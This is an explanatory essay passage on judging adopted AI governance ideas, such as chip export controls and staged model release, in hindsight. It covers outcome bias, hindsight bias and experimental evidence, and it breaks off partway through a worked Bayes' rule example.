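# Judging adopted AI governance ideas in hindsight: outcome bias and fair assessment

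## What a verdict on an adopted idea is about

AI governance is the body of laws, company rules, technical standards and informal norms that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it began as proposals from researchers, officials or companies. Once a proposal is adopted, people tend to call it right or wrong according to what happens next. Such a verdict mixes the quality of the original judgement with luck, and it often leaves out what would have happened without the policy.

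This section uses three adopted ideas as cases. US chip export controls are licensing rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and so limit its access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Staged release means publishing progressively stronger versions of a model while watching for misuse, as the American company OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a company's published rule linking dangerous AI capabilities to the safeguards the company should have in place. Critics cite, for example, the lack of visible misuse after GPT-2's release as evidence against staged release, and the strong models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence against the chip controls.

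### Four questions inside one

"Was the idea a mistake?" contains four separate questions:

1. Was it a sound bet on what people could know at the time?
2. Did it have the intended effect?
3. Was the effect worth its cost?
4. Did the people responsible carry it out as proposed?

The answers can differ even in a case as simple as carrying an umbrella. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022), a column about a favourite phrase of the economist Richard Zeckhauser, imagines a day with a 95% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is a good decision, even though its owner will have carried it for nothing if the day stays dry. In that case she achieves her aim of staying dry, but the umbrella plays no part in it. Now suppose that it rains, but she has left the umbrella in a café and gets soaked. Bringing it was still the right decision, and the soaking is no evidence that umbrellas fail to keep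 people dry, because she wasn't using hers.

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) separates process evaluation, which covers how officials delivered a policy, from impact evaluation, which covers the changes the policy caused, and value-for-money evaluation, which weighs its benefits against its costs. Impact evaluation compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the government had not adopted the policy or had adopted a named alternative. The difference is the policy's effect. The manual contrasts impact evaluation with benefits management, which tracks promised improvements without examining what caused them. A commentator who cites a good Chinese model as proof that the chip controls failed is doing something close to benefits management, and has not yet named a counterfactual.

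Whether a government carried out an idea should be assessed separately, because governments announce more than they can be shown to do. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how AI policy commitments turn into practice, cites a review that found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40 percent of 45 US federal AI requirements. Agencies may have implemented some of the others without leaving a public record, but anyone judging one of those by its results would first have to find out whether an agency acted on it.

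It is harder to tell from an evaluation whether adopting the idea was a sound decision. British practice is to assess this beforehand by appraising the options. A value-for-money evaluation then compares the actual costs and benefits with those the appraisal predicted. A shortfall could come from a careless forecast or from bad luck after a careful one, and a judge has to examine the original decision to tell which.

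### What makes a decision good

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given the options, evidence, probabilities and stakes at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who called every real decision a bet and held that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". An ex ante judgement uses only what people could know when they decided, while an ex post judgement also uses what they learned afterwards.

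The usual measure of a bet is its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agency must decide whether to require a safety test before companies release a certain kind of AI model. On the best evidence, the chance of a serious accident is 10%, and an accident would cost $100 million. The test costs $5 million and would prevent four out of five such accidents.

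| How things stand | Chance | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident was coming | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| An accident was coming and the test catches it | 8% | 100 | 5 |
| An accident was coming and the test misses it | 2% | 100 | 105 |
| Expected loss | | 10 | 7 |

Requiring the test is better by 3 on average. Yet in 92 cases out of 100, the agency ends up 5 worse off than without it, either because no accident was coming or because the test missed the one that was. The whole advantage comes from the other 8 cases, in which the test prevents an accident. An outsider cannot tell those 8 from the 90 in which no accident was coming, because no accident happens in either.

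With these costs, the test is worth its price whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 6.25%, because preventing four-fifths of the expected damage is then worth more than 5. Someone who thinks the agency chose badly therefore has to argue that the evidence available at the time supported a lower chance, or that the agency was wrong about the damage, the price or the reliability of the test. Whether an accident then happened is at most evidence about those figures.

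An agency gets no credit for correctly calculating expected value from carelessly guessed probabilities, because the probabilities that count are the ones the evidence supported. Calculating expected value is also only part of making a good decision. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of American transport officials, adds that a decision should fit the organisation's values, be practical, and leave room to change course when new information arrives. Expected value can account for some of this if the judge describes the options fully. For example, a test requirement that lapses after two years unless the agency renews it is a different option from a permanent one, and may have a higher expected value.

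### Good decisions with bad outcomes, and the reverse

A good bet can lose and a bad one can win, so there are four combinations of bet and result. Mark Otto, a retired US government statistician, names all four in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). The table applies his names to the agency and its test.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Deserved win: the agency requires the test and no accident happens | Bad beat: the agency requires the test and an accident slips through |
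| Bad decision | Dumb luck: the agency skips the test and no accident happens | Just deserts: the agency skips the test and an accident happens |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices that the process was flawed. The agency that skips the test will get away with it nine times in ten. Anyone is unlikely to investigate, because, as Baron and Hershey note, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

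A case from Otto's own field, duck hunting management, shows how hard it can be to place a real decision in such a table. American regulators had a model that recommended how generous each hunting season should be. In a dry year with few ducks it recommended another generous season, and the technical team went along, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the method. The team later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken the full season on offer. Otto leaves it open whether the team had made a good decision or had been lucky. The later duck population could not settle the question, because the recommended hunting never fully took place.

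### Two biases and a philosophical problem

Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Hindsight bias is thinking that a known outcome was more predictable beforehand than people who don't know the outcome judge it to be. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 put Barack Obama's chance of winning the US presidency at about 60%, but after he won remembered putting it at at least 80%.

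Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse because both make a judge harsher after a bad result. The agency that required the test suffered an accident anyway, which had a 2% chance of happening. A judge who now feels that anyone could have seen a 30% chance is showing hindsight bias. A judge who accepts the 2% and agrees that the test was the better bet, but still rates the agency lower because of the accident, is showing outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's account, an outcome can affect an evaluation either by changing the judged probability or directly. In their experiments they told people the probabilities, which ruled out the first effect, and ratings still changed with the outcome. Outside the laboratory, the two biases can add up.

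Neither bias is a reason to ignore what happened. Roese and Vohs describe a doctor who finds a tumour on a recent X-ray and testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, where the unaided eye sees nothing. The doctor may use the new X-ray to treat the patient, but is wrong to use it to fault the colleague. In the same way, officials deciding whether to keep the chip controls should use everything they have learned since the first ones, while a judge of the original decision has to set aside most of that, but not all, because outcomes sometimes reveal what the evidence of the day supported. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues on this ground that becoming more confident in hindsight is often rational. The size of hindsight bias is also open to question. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,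 records three replications of the founding 1975 experiment, of which one succeeded and two failed.

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases in which people rightly receive different moral judgements, such as more or less blame, because of something outside their control. They disagree over whether such cases exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the problem arises because most people accept that we may judge others only for what they control, yet they blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim happened to trip as the bullet arrived, so the shot missed.

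In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń describe two careful drivers, Frank and Su. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. People who read about only one of the drivers tend to blame Frank more than Su, but the vast majority of those who read about both judge them alike. In their experiments, learning that harm had occurred led people to think it had been more probable beforehand, and so to see the person as more negligent and more blameworthy. Some of what looks like moral luck may therefore be hindsight bias. Hindsight bias does not explain the whole effect, though, because the outcome itself still influenced how much punishment people thought was deserved.

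We can judge a policy idea without settling the philosophical dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. An agency whose sensible test missed an accident may owe the victims compensation and the public an explanation. We can believe this, and even believe the agency deserves some blame, without rating its decision any lower.

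### Why AI governance invites the error

The National Academies use poker to explain that the right play is the one most likely to win, even at 51%, and that it succeeds over many hands. A player can accept losing one hand because there will be thousands more. Baron and Hershey add that an outcome can teach a decision maker about the odds only within a sequence of similar decisions. Governments and AI companies make few comparable decisions, and AI governance has hardly had time to produce such a sequence. Writers on the subject use cases from other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, draws on tobacco, oil, pesticides, building codes and seat belts, but cautions that AI need not follow the same path as the tobacco and oil industries.

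The rules also change while people are judging them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the ways this happens: a new law replaces an executive order, guidance fills in details the law lacked, a budget arrives after the mandate, or a court changes what the existing text covers. An assessment without a cut-off date can grade a combination of rules that were never in force together. Records are also uneven, so failing to find a provision does not prove that it is absent.

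Adopted AI governance policies also lack a control group. The UK government recommends planning for a comparison group before a policy starts, if possible by allocating the policy at random. That can work for a job-training scheme, but governments won't apply export controls to a randomly chosen half of Chinese laboratories. Estimates of what would have happened without the controls therefore have to rely on argument and indirect evidence, and supporters and critics can each produce their own.

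Finally, many AI policies aim to prevent harms that may never appear, with or without the policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against holding policy action to too high a standard of evidence. The warning concerns decisions not yet taken, but the same standard also does harm when applied in hindsight. If only a visible disaster can justify a precaution, every precaution that works will look unnecessary. But the absence of a disaster also makes a useless precaution easy to defend. In the safety test example, 98 cases in 100 end without an accident, and in 90 of those 98 the test made no difference.

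A fair assessment therefore has to take several steps. Assessors first consider how strongly knowing the outcome distorts their judgement, then decide how much the outcome may count as evidence. Next, they examine the decision as it stood at the time. The example here is the staged release of GPT-2. They then estimate what would have happened without the policy, with the US chip controls as the worked case, and separate the idea from its execution, with responsible scaling policies as the example. Finally, they organise the review so that knowing the outcome does less harm, and say what an assessment in hindsight can and cannot establish.

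## How strongly knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Psychologists usually measure outcome bias by describing a decision, varying only how it turned out, and asking people to rate it. People nearly always rate the decision higher when things went well, by between about a twentieth and nearly a fifth of the rating scale. Studies of sports coaches, football reporters and voters suggest that something similar happens when the stakes are real, although other explanations are harder to rule out in those studies.

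### The 1988 experiments

In the first experiment by Baron and Hershey, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Across seven pairs of cases like this, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well.

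The same students read both versions of each case, spaced apart, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. They rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs. When their ratings differed, they favoured the success almost five times as often as the failure.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successful decisions.

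Rating a decision lower after a patient dies can be reasonable. In ordinary life a judge rarely knows everything the physician knew, and the death may be evidence that the physician overlooked a warning sign. An experiment has to rule out this explanation to show bias. Baron and Hershey therefore told raters the odds. In later experiments they also told raters that the decision maker knew nothing more than they did, and in one that the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation. With this information, raters could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its outcome.

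Gambles give a cleaner test than medical cases, because readers can't suspect that the outcome reflects something undisclosed about the patient. In the third experiment, 40 people read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. Across four pairs of gambles, ratings averaged 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss.

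The outcome of the option that the man turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the sure $200, people rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The average gap across such pairs was 5.03 points. Policy reviewers sometimes see roughly how a rejected option might have turned out, for example when another country makes the opposite choice. If that country does well, they may think less of the original decision, even if it was merely lucky.

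In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 29 people to rate medical decisions and predict how competent the physician would be in future. They excluded the answers of people who thought outcomes should count. The remaining raters still rated decisions that had turned out well 2.90 points higher on a 60-point scale. They also rated the physicians who made those decisions 3.41 points higher on a competence scale from 0 to 100.

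People who rate two versions of the same case might infer that the outcome ought to matter, so in the fifth experiment each of 111 students saw only one version. They imagined that another student was choosing between two card decks for them both, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other held an unknown mix. The other student drew from one deck and then the other.

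If the other student starts with the unknown deck and draws a winning red card, this is slight evidence that the deck holds many red cards, so there is a good argument for staying with it. After a losing black card, there is a good argument for switching. The other student switched in both cases, and so chose better after losing than after winning. The raters could see this evidence of decision quality, but the outcome outweighed it and they trusted the winner more. After a win, 13 raters became more willing to let the other student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

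### Why outcomes change ratings

Baron and Hershey suggested that people who know an outcome pay more attention to the arguments it supports. After a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to the surgery than it did before, even when someone judging the decision tries to consider the case afresh.

Baron and Hershey tested this explanation in their second experiment by asking 41 people to rate the importance of each argument for and against a decision. If the explanation is right, people should give more weight to the arguments in favour after a success. They did so when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision was whether to order a diagnostic test. In the gambles, the weights shifted with the outcome of the chosen option but not with the outcome of the rejected one. Baron and Hershey could not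 explain why the medical cases differed, and concluded that attention to arguments accounts for at most part of the bias.

Some raters who thought outcomes should count explained why. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", treating luck as a lasting trait. Others relied on the rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions. That rule often works, but Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that it could not work in them.

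### A larger replication

A sample of 20 students gives only a rough idea of how large an effect is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each person read one version of the heart case, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

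People rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. On this seven-point scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered", 1 means correct although the opposite would also be reasonable, and 0 means that the two options are equally good. The averages are about one step apart, and even when the operation failed, the average rating slightly favoured operating.

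Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. They give 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988, but warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly because each student in 1988 rated every version.

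The difference between physicians and patients may matter for judging officials, who, like physicians, decide on other people's behalf. After a success, people rated the physician's and the patient's decisions alike. After a failure, they rated the physician's at 0.45 and the patient's at 0.90. Part of the reason was an ethical objection from some raters that the patient should have made the choice. More people raised ethical concerns about the physician after a failure (29) than after a success (16). The objection applies equally whatever the outcome, so the failure seems to have brought it to mind.

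Unlike most of the students in 1988, these participants generally thought that outcomes should count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Of the 705 people who completed the survey, only 44 answered that outcomes definitely or probably should not count. Those 44 also showed the bias, rating the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64). With so few people the estimate is imprecise, and the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

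This makes it less clear what the main result measures. Someone who rates a success higher because they believe a good decision is one that works is applying a different standard from Baron and Hershey's, not making a mistake. The 44 are better evidence of bias because they broke a rule they themselves accepted. But their number may be unreliable, since Aiyer and colleagues asked about the rule only after people had rated the decision, and some may have answered to justify their rating.

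Aiyer and colleagues also found that people who read about a success were more likely to think that most others would have made the same choice. This belief accounted for roughly 15% of the effect, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. They found no sign that people's views on responsibility, or on whether outcomes should count, explained the bias.

The replication also used only one scenario from the original set, a medical one. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which may have made the outcome more prominent. Neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so neither can show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

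The table below compares the experiments. The last column divides each gap by the length of the scale, which allows only a rough comparison because the cases and designs differed.

| Experiment | People | What they rated | Gap between good and bad outcome | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, first | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 out of 6 | 12% |
| 1988, second | 41 | Medical decisions | 3.50 to 4.97 out of 60 | 6% to 8% |
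| 1988, third | 40 | Gambles, by the result of the chosen option | 9.91 out of 60 | 17% |
| 1988, third | 40 | Gambles, by the result of the option turned down | 5.03 out of 60 | 8% |
| 1988, fourth | 29 | Medical decisions | 2.90 out of 60 | 5% |
| 2023 replication | 692 | One heart operation | 1.11 out of 6 | 18% |

### When the judge does not know the odds

The raters in these experiments were given the odds, but a reviewer of a real policy has to estimate what was likely beforehand while already knowing what happened, and so is open to hindsight bias as well. In the founding paper on this bias, published in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some groups read only the account. Others were also told that one of four possible outcomes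 had happened, which was false for most of these groups. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. A military stalemate without a peace settlement got 32% from students who had read no outcome and 48% from those who had read that the war ended this way. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who believed the reported outcome had happened judged it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

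The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Someone reviewing a policy could make the same mistake by assuming that officials should have noticed the old memos and warnings that fit the result.

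Fischhoff then told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Even when trying to disregard the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others who had not been told the outcome had known.

Later studies leave the size of hindsight bias less certain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which means that knowing the outcome accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. They also found that the effect can be unusually large for "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, and that it changes with familiarity with the task. FORRT records three replications of Fischhoff's paper. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60, and the other two failed.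 A reviewer should therefore expect some distortion from hindsight without assuming a particular amount.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom assign good and bad outcomes at random, so some study results that chance largely decided, such as basketball games won by one point. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, used more than 20,000 NBA games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to *The Blame Game*, an article about the study by one of the economists in Behavioral Scientist. A close result is weak evidence of how good a team is, since teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had almost identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

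The three economists also looked at free throws, the unopposed shots a player takes after a foul. A coach has almost no influence over how accurately opponents shoot them. Yet if opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters in the next game. The effect is small but hard to explain except as a response to luck. According to BYU News, the economists estimated that hasty changes made each team lose about one extra game per season.

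This study measures outcome bias indirectly, through line-up changes rather than ratings. The coaches were also reacting to the results of their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey had not tested. *Replication* (2023), in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football's National Football League. In some instances the effect had weakened over time.

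Close results also affect how people rate others. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compares coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. A narrow loss sharply lowered the ratings and tripled player turnover. The bias was stronger when coaches used their own judgement to incorporate less complete performance measures. Evidence about a policy's effects is often similarly incomplete, which would make its reviewers more prone to the bias.

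Reporters who had no stake in the result also showed the effect. Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura (2019), in *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance*, studied the ratings that reporters for the website Goal gave to 1,157 players in 43 matches that ended in penalty shoot-outs. Earlier research suggests that the result of a shoot-out is unrelated to how the teams played during the match. Players on the winning side still tended to get higher ratings, even after the researchers excluded everyone who had taken part in the shoot-out, so the reporters were not simply rewarding good penalties.

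The evidence that Aiyer and colleagues cite suggests that expertise does not remove the problem either. In one experiment, journal reviewers read manuscripts that were identical except for the results, and recommended publication more often when the findings were positive than when they were null. Other research found that investment outcomes affected people's trust in financial agents even when chance alone determined those outcomes. However, there is some evidence that seniority weakens outcome bias among doctors.

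Voters' judgements matter most to governments, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

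This is an imperfect test of outcome bias because relief and preparedness differ in other ways. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness mostly pays for public goods. Preparedness is also less visible, and its benefits may arrive after the president who paid for it has left office. Healy and Malhotra mention that voters may be willing to reward prevention but unable to tell that it worked, because they cannot see how bad the disaster would have been without it.

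*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief drawing on a 2022 paper, takes a more optimistic view of voters and argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. The two findings are compatible if voters want governments to prepare but don't notice when they do.

### Judges of AI policy

None of these studies asked anyone to judge an AI policy, and none tested policy officials or language models used as judges. The bias will probably run in the same direction for AI policy, because it has appeared among students, online participants, coaches and reporters. Its size is harder to predict, because hindsight bias could make the distortion larger for reviewers of AI policy, but some of them are senior experts, who may be less susceptible.

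AI policy also differs from the experiments in that people disagree about what the outcome was. A patient either survives an operation or does not, but supporters and critics of the chip controls interpret the same Chinese models differently, as signs of success or of failure. Reviewers may therefore see the outcome that fits their existing opinion and take it as confirmation.

In the replication, people who learned that the operation had failed rated the decision about one step lower on a seven-step scale than people who learned that it had succeeded. If one reviewer rated the chip controls while they seemed to be working and another did so after DeepSeek's strong models appeared, a gap of about one step between their ratings could come from the outcome alone. This is only a rough guide, and because individual ratings in the replication varied widely, it can't show that a particular reviewer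 is biased. But a reviewer who calls the original decision inexcusable, when others had thought it correct, differs from them by much more than one step and should be able to point to evidence that officials had at the time.

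## Decide how much the outcome may count

Reviewers who ignored outcomes entirely would avoid outcome bias but discard evidence. How much an outcome should change the verdict depends on what the reviewer doesn't know about the decision and on how often sound ideas fail.

### What an outcome can reveal

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating the decision, and joint information is what both know. In their cases, judge information includes the outcome. Suppose an agency lets a company release an AI model, and criminals then use it for fraud. The published test results are joint information, and the fraud is judge information. A tester's private warning to the agency, if there was one, is actor information.

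The agency could not have known about the fraud, so the fraud has no direct bearing on whether the decision was good, but it can have an indirect one. The fraud gives a judge who has not seen the agency's files more reason to suspect that the agency received a private warning. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference, and even think that someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident may reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision. But an outcome is no evidence of how much the decision maker valued each possible result.

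American courts disagree about such inferences. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, opens with a police officer who shot and killed a driver and said the driver had moved as if to reach for a weapon. Most judges on the appeals court thought it irrelevant that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known this when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin argues that an outcome is relevant whenever it is more probable under one side's account of events than under the other's.

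In *Finding Error*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2003) argues that it is rational to judge what other people knew by what happened when they may have been in a position to know how likely the outcome was and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. An AI company whose model causes harm often meets both conditions, since it tested the model and has reasons to withhold embarrassing results. A legislature that relied on published research meets neither, so a harmful outcome is weak evidence of what it knew.

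Sanchirico uses these conditions to question a well-known experiment about a city that did not pay anyone to watch for debris under its new drawbridge in winter. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who judged the risk beforehand put the chance of a flood above 10%, compared with well over half of those who learned that a flood had happened. But in the story, the city had run the bridge for several months and probably knew more about it than the participants did, so some of the difference may be a fair inference about the city's knowledge.

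A calculation by Sanchirico shows how strong such an inference should be. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball from it to a first group, and puts the ball back. A second group knows that the first has seen a ball but doesn't know its colour. If the ball was red, the first group should be 75% sure that the urn is mostly red. At this point the second group should think there is a 50% chance that the ball was red.

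The experimenter now draws a red ball in front of everyone. The second group should become 75% sure that the urn is mostly red, but only 62.5% sure that the first group's ball was red (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If the first group stands for officials, the second for reviewers, and a mostly red urn for a real danger, the outcome raises the reviewers' estimate that the danger was real by 25 percentage points. It raises their estimate that the officials had a warning sign by only 12.5 points. Reviewers who have become sure that a danger was real should therefore be less sure that officials had reason to expect it.

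### Hedden's two arguments

Hedden defends shifts of opinion in hindsight on two grounds. The first, which resembles Baron and Hershey's point about actor information, is that learning that something happened is evidence about what evidence existed beforehand. In one study, people were given expert testimony and an official declaration that the track was hazardous, and asked to judge how probable a train derailment had been. A long-serving railway employee would still have seen things that no briefing could convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so someone who learns that the train derailed should think it more likely that the employee's evidence pointed towards a derailment.

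This argument fails if someone has been planting misleading evidence. Hedden imagines an evil demon doing this. A judge who then learns the truth should become less confident that the evidence had supported it. In a milder case, an agency might rely on a company that hid its worst test results. An accident would then be weak evidence against the agency, though it may be strong evidence against the company.

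The second argument applies even to a judge with the complete file, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. Hedden describes someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the calculation. One version gives a 99.9% chance that an exposed person will get the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst thinks they are equally likely to be right. On learning that an exposed person did get the cancer, the analyst should be almost certain that the first version was correct and that the data had supported a high risk all along.

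Most policy evidence is easier to misread than a formula. For example, officials may have had a trend line that pointed to rapid progress in AI and specialists who gave reasons to expect a slowdown. If rapid progress followed, that is some evidence that the trend deserved more weight at the time. Hedden makes the same point about choosing between a simple hypothesis and one that fits the data more closely.

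Neither argument justifies an unlimited shift. Suppose a reviewer has the whole file but can't tell whether it supported a 5% or a 15% chance of serious misuse. The reviewer thinks the two readings are equally likely and puts the chance at 10%. Serious misuse then happens, which is three times as probable on the second reading as on the first. The reviewer should now be 75% sure of the second reading, which raises the estimate to 12.5%. Claiming that the evidence had plainly supported 40% would go far beyond what the outcome justifies.

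More generally, the justified shift equals the variance of the possible readings (their average squared distance from the estimate) divided by the estimate. Here that is 0.0025 divided by 0.10, or 2.5 percentage points. In Fischhoff's first experiment the average shift was 10.8 points. For someone who started at 50%, a shift that large would be justified only if they had been undecided between readings of about 27% and 73%. Some of Fischhoff's students may have been that unsure about unfamiliar wars, but officials and reviewers who have studied a file for months should usually be less unsure.

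Hedden accepts that people can revise their estimates too far, or revise them because they want closure or want to protect their self-esteem, but still holds to the main claim. In *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News profile, Hedden calls reassessing the likelihood of a railway crash after the event "perfectly rational and what we should expect".

### Replies and limits

One objection is that a perfectly rational judge would never be unsure what a body of evidence supports, so the second argument excuses poor reasoning. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner could learn that someone had slipped them a drug that distorts most people's logic without their noticing, and should then doubt their own conclusions. If the objection still succeeds, shifting in hindsight remains the right response for people who fall short of the ideal, as reviewers of AI policy certainly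 do.

It matters more whether Hedden's arguments undermine the experiments. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them, use them in explanations and design studies around them. Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles support this reply, because raters knew the odds and had no complicated evidence to misread.

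Other experiments are more open to doubt. Sanchirico suggests that people who rated the medical decisions may have imagined that the physician knew more about the patient than the description included. In the card-deck experiment, students who did not understand the probabilities may have credited the other student with knowledge they themselves lacked. Sanchirico raises no such objection to the gambles. Fischhoff's students were not given odds, so Hedden's second argument could justify part of their shift.

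Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the shift is a mistake because, as with the two drivers, the outcome matters much less to people who consider both versions of a story. This suggests that people don't endorse most of the effect on reflection. A defender of Hedden could answer that seeing two otherwise identical stories side by side makes it obvious that the facts beforehand were the same, which removes the uncertainty that makes an outcome informative. Real reviewers see only one version of events, so they are uncertain about those facts, but they are also swayed by the outcome itself.

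A related dispute is about whether people should use an outcome to work out what they used to think. Suppose a law has failed, and a commentator can't remember how likely they had thought that was. If their opinions usually track the truth, the failure is evidence that they had been fairly worried, so it seems rational for them to raise their estimate of how worried they had been. Sanchirico treats this use of hindsight as an error when people are asking what they themselves would have thought without knowing the result. Critics of the argument can add that an honest estimate given at the time was the person's opinion.

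The disagreement disappears if the commentator wrote a number down, because the right answer is to copy that number. Without a record, the commentator can only guess at their past opinion, and the outcome has already influenced that guess. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to people who say, after a policy fails, that they had always expected it to.

Psychologists have also disagreed about when outcomes are fair evidence. Hershey and Baron, who had demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, criticised other research in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) for calling such judgements biased without showing it. They argued that an outcome can be a valid but imperfect sign of decision quality whenever the decision maker had, or should have had, more information than the judge. In *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Lipshitz replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the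 consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, a bad outcome must have come from a bad decision. He added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

Lipshitz is right that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, and right to be wary of anyone who reasons as if it did. But if bad decisions lead to that outcome more often than good ones do, the outcome makes it more probable that the decision was bad, and we can calculate by how much.

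### One case, worked through

In an invented case, a government has adopted an AI governance idea. Before considering the outcome, a reviewer thinks there is a 0.60 probability that the idea was sound, meaning a good bet at the time. The reviewer also estimates that the probability of an idea of this kind turning out badly is 0.30 if it is sound and 0.50 if it is unsound. The idea then turns out badly.

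Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes three steps:

1. The probability that the idea was sound and turned out badly is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18.
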